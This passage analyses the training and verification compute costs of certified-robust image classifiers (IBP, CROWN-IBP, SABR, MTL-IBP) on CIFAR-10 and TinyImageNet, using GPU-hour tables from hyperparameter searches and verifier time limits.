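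The GPU measurements fall between these two cases. The 3,200-epoch IBP run took 11.2 hours on four GPUs, and the short schedule took 2.6 hours on one. Elapsed time fell by a factor of 4.3, and total GPU time fell by a factor of 17.

The GPU times don't measure how long the original recipe took on TPUs. Zhang and colleagues report a batch size of 128 for their CIFAR-10 timings, but their main TPU experiments used 1,024. If the 3,200-epoch GPU run used batches of 128, it made about 1.25 million updates, more than twelve times as many as the original recipe. The measured GPU-seconds are therefore a better guide to the compute needed to process the images 3,200 times than to how long the original training took.

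### Tuning multiplies the schedule

Published epoch counts cover one training run, but researchers usually train many networks before choosing one. Gowal and colleagues tried two final values of κ and kept the better network, so each CIFAR-10 result required at least 6,400 epochs.

Zhang and colleagues trained 33 networks per method to study the trade-off between standard and verified error at 8/255, using 11 starting values of κ for each of three final values. They left the other settings unchanged, so each network took 3,200 epochs and the IBP experiments alone took 105,600. This would take almost 1,500 GPU-hours on the GPUs from the timing comparison.

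Shorter schedules allow researchers to test many more settings with the same number of epochs. For each method and benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues ran three automated searches of 100 trials each, training a new network in every trial. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, each run lasted 260 epochs, so the 300 trials for each method took 78,000 epochs. The earlier κ study used more epochs than that to train only 33 networks. The previous large comparison, CTBENCH, needed up to 250 evaluations.

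The next table gives the time for the searches on CNN-7. Each search ran on one Nvidia H100, a much faster GPU than those in the earlier comparisons.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 96 h | 159 h | 758 h |
| CROWN-IBP | 318 h | 457 h | 1,568 h |
| SABR | 227 h | 297 h | 1,495 h |
| MTL-IBP | 237 h | 340 h | 1,577 h |

Together, these searches took about 7,500 hours, or more than 300 days on one GPU. TinyImageNet accounts for over 70% of the total because it has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10 and each image has four times as many pixels.

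For IBP, tuning time is almost proportional to the length of the schedule. The schedule at 8/255 has 260 epochs, 1.6 times the 160 used at 2/255, and tuning took 1.7 times as long. If the times in the table cover all 300 trials, an IBP trial took about 19 minutes at 2/255 and 32 minutes at 8/255, or roughly 7 seconds per epoch in both cases, including a quick check of each network with incomplete verifiers. The same kind of epoch took 54.8 seconds on the RTX 2080 Ti, although the newer runs also used larger batches.

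At this speed, a single 3,200-epoch run would take about 6.4 hours, which is no longer a serious obstacle. But 300 such runs for one method at one radius would take about 1,900 hours, or 80 days, on one GPU. The short schedule reduces this to four days.

The method still affects how long each training step takes. At 2/255, tuning CROWN-IBP took 3.3 times as long as tuning IBP, partly because Kaulen and colleagues turned loss fusion off on CIFAR-10 to get better results. SABR and MTL-IBP took about 2.4 and 2.5 times as long as IBP. Both attack the training images, and the search allowed between one and ten attack steps, so the time per epoch varied from trial to trial.

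Widening the network increased training time less than it increased the amount of arithmetic. A wide version of CNN-7 has four times as many filters per layer as a narrow version, so most of its convolutions require 16 times as many multiplications. Yet the IBP search at 2/255 took only 2.2 times as long (164 hours instead of 75). The factor for CROWN-IBP was 3.0. The smaller networks probably don't fully use an H100, so fixed overhead takes up much of the time for each step.

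### Verification can cost more than training

Complete verifiers certify more images than IBP but take much longer. Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image and applied the complete verifier only to the best networks from each search. The table gives the times for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The training time is the average per trial, again assuming that the tuning times cover all 300 trials.

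| Method | Training, per network | Networks verified | Verification, total | Verification, per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 19 min | 11 | 226 h | 21 h |
| CROWN-IBP | 64 min | 10 | 752 h | 75 h |
| SABR | 45 min | 11 | 1,590 h | 145 h |
| MTL-IBP | 47 min | 10 | 1,315 h | 131 h |

Verifying one MTL-IBP network took about 170 times as long as training it. For the four methods together, verification took 3,883 hours and tuning took 877. On TinyImageNet, however, tuning took about three times as long as verification.

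Verification took longest at 2/255, although TinyImageNet has a smaller radius and larger images. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this to the large number of images at 2/255 that only the complete verifier can certify. On the other benchmarks, faster verifiers often certify most of the robust images. At 8/255, verification took between 25 and 43 hours per network and differed little between the methods.

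A shorter time limit greatly reduces the total time. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. (The starting totals differ slightly from those in the table because the paper gives two sets of figures.) The researchers describe the saving as more than tenfold, but here it is between six- and sevenfold. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds, which reduced the total from 208 to 119 hours for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 for SABR.

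These shorter limits certify somewhat fewer images but select almost the same networks. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend short limits for choosing between networks and long ones only for the final published figures. Running fewer training trials did more harm. Fifty trials per search usually gave a good approximation of the final result, but in some cases important improvements appeared only after 75 trials. They advise researchers with little computing time to shorten verification before cutting trials, and they want the field to favour networks that need little computation to verify.
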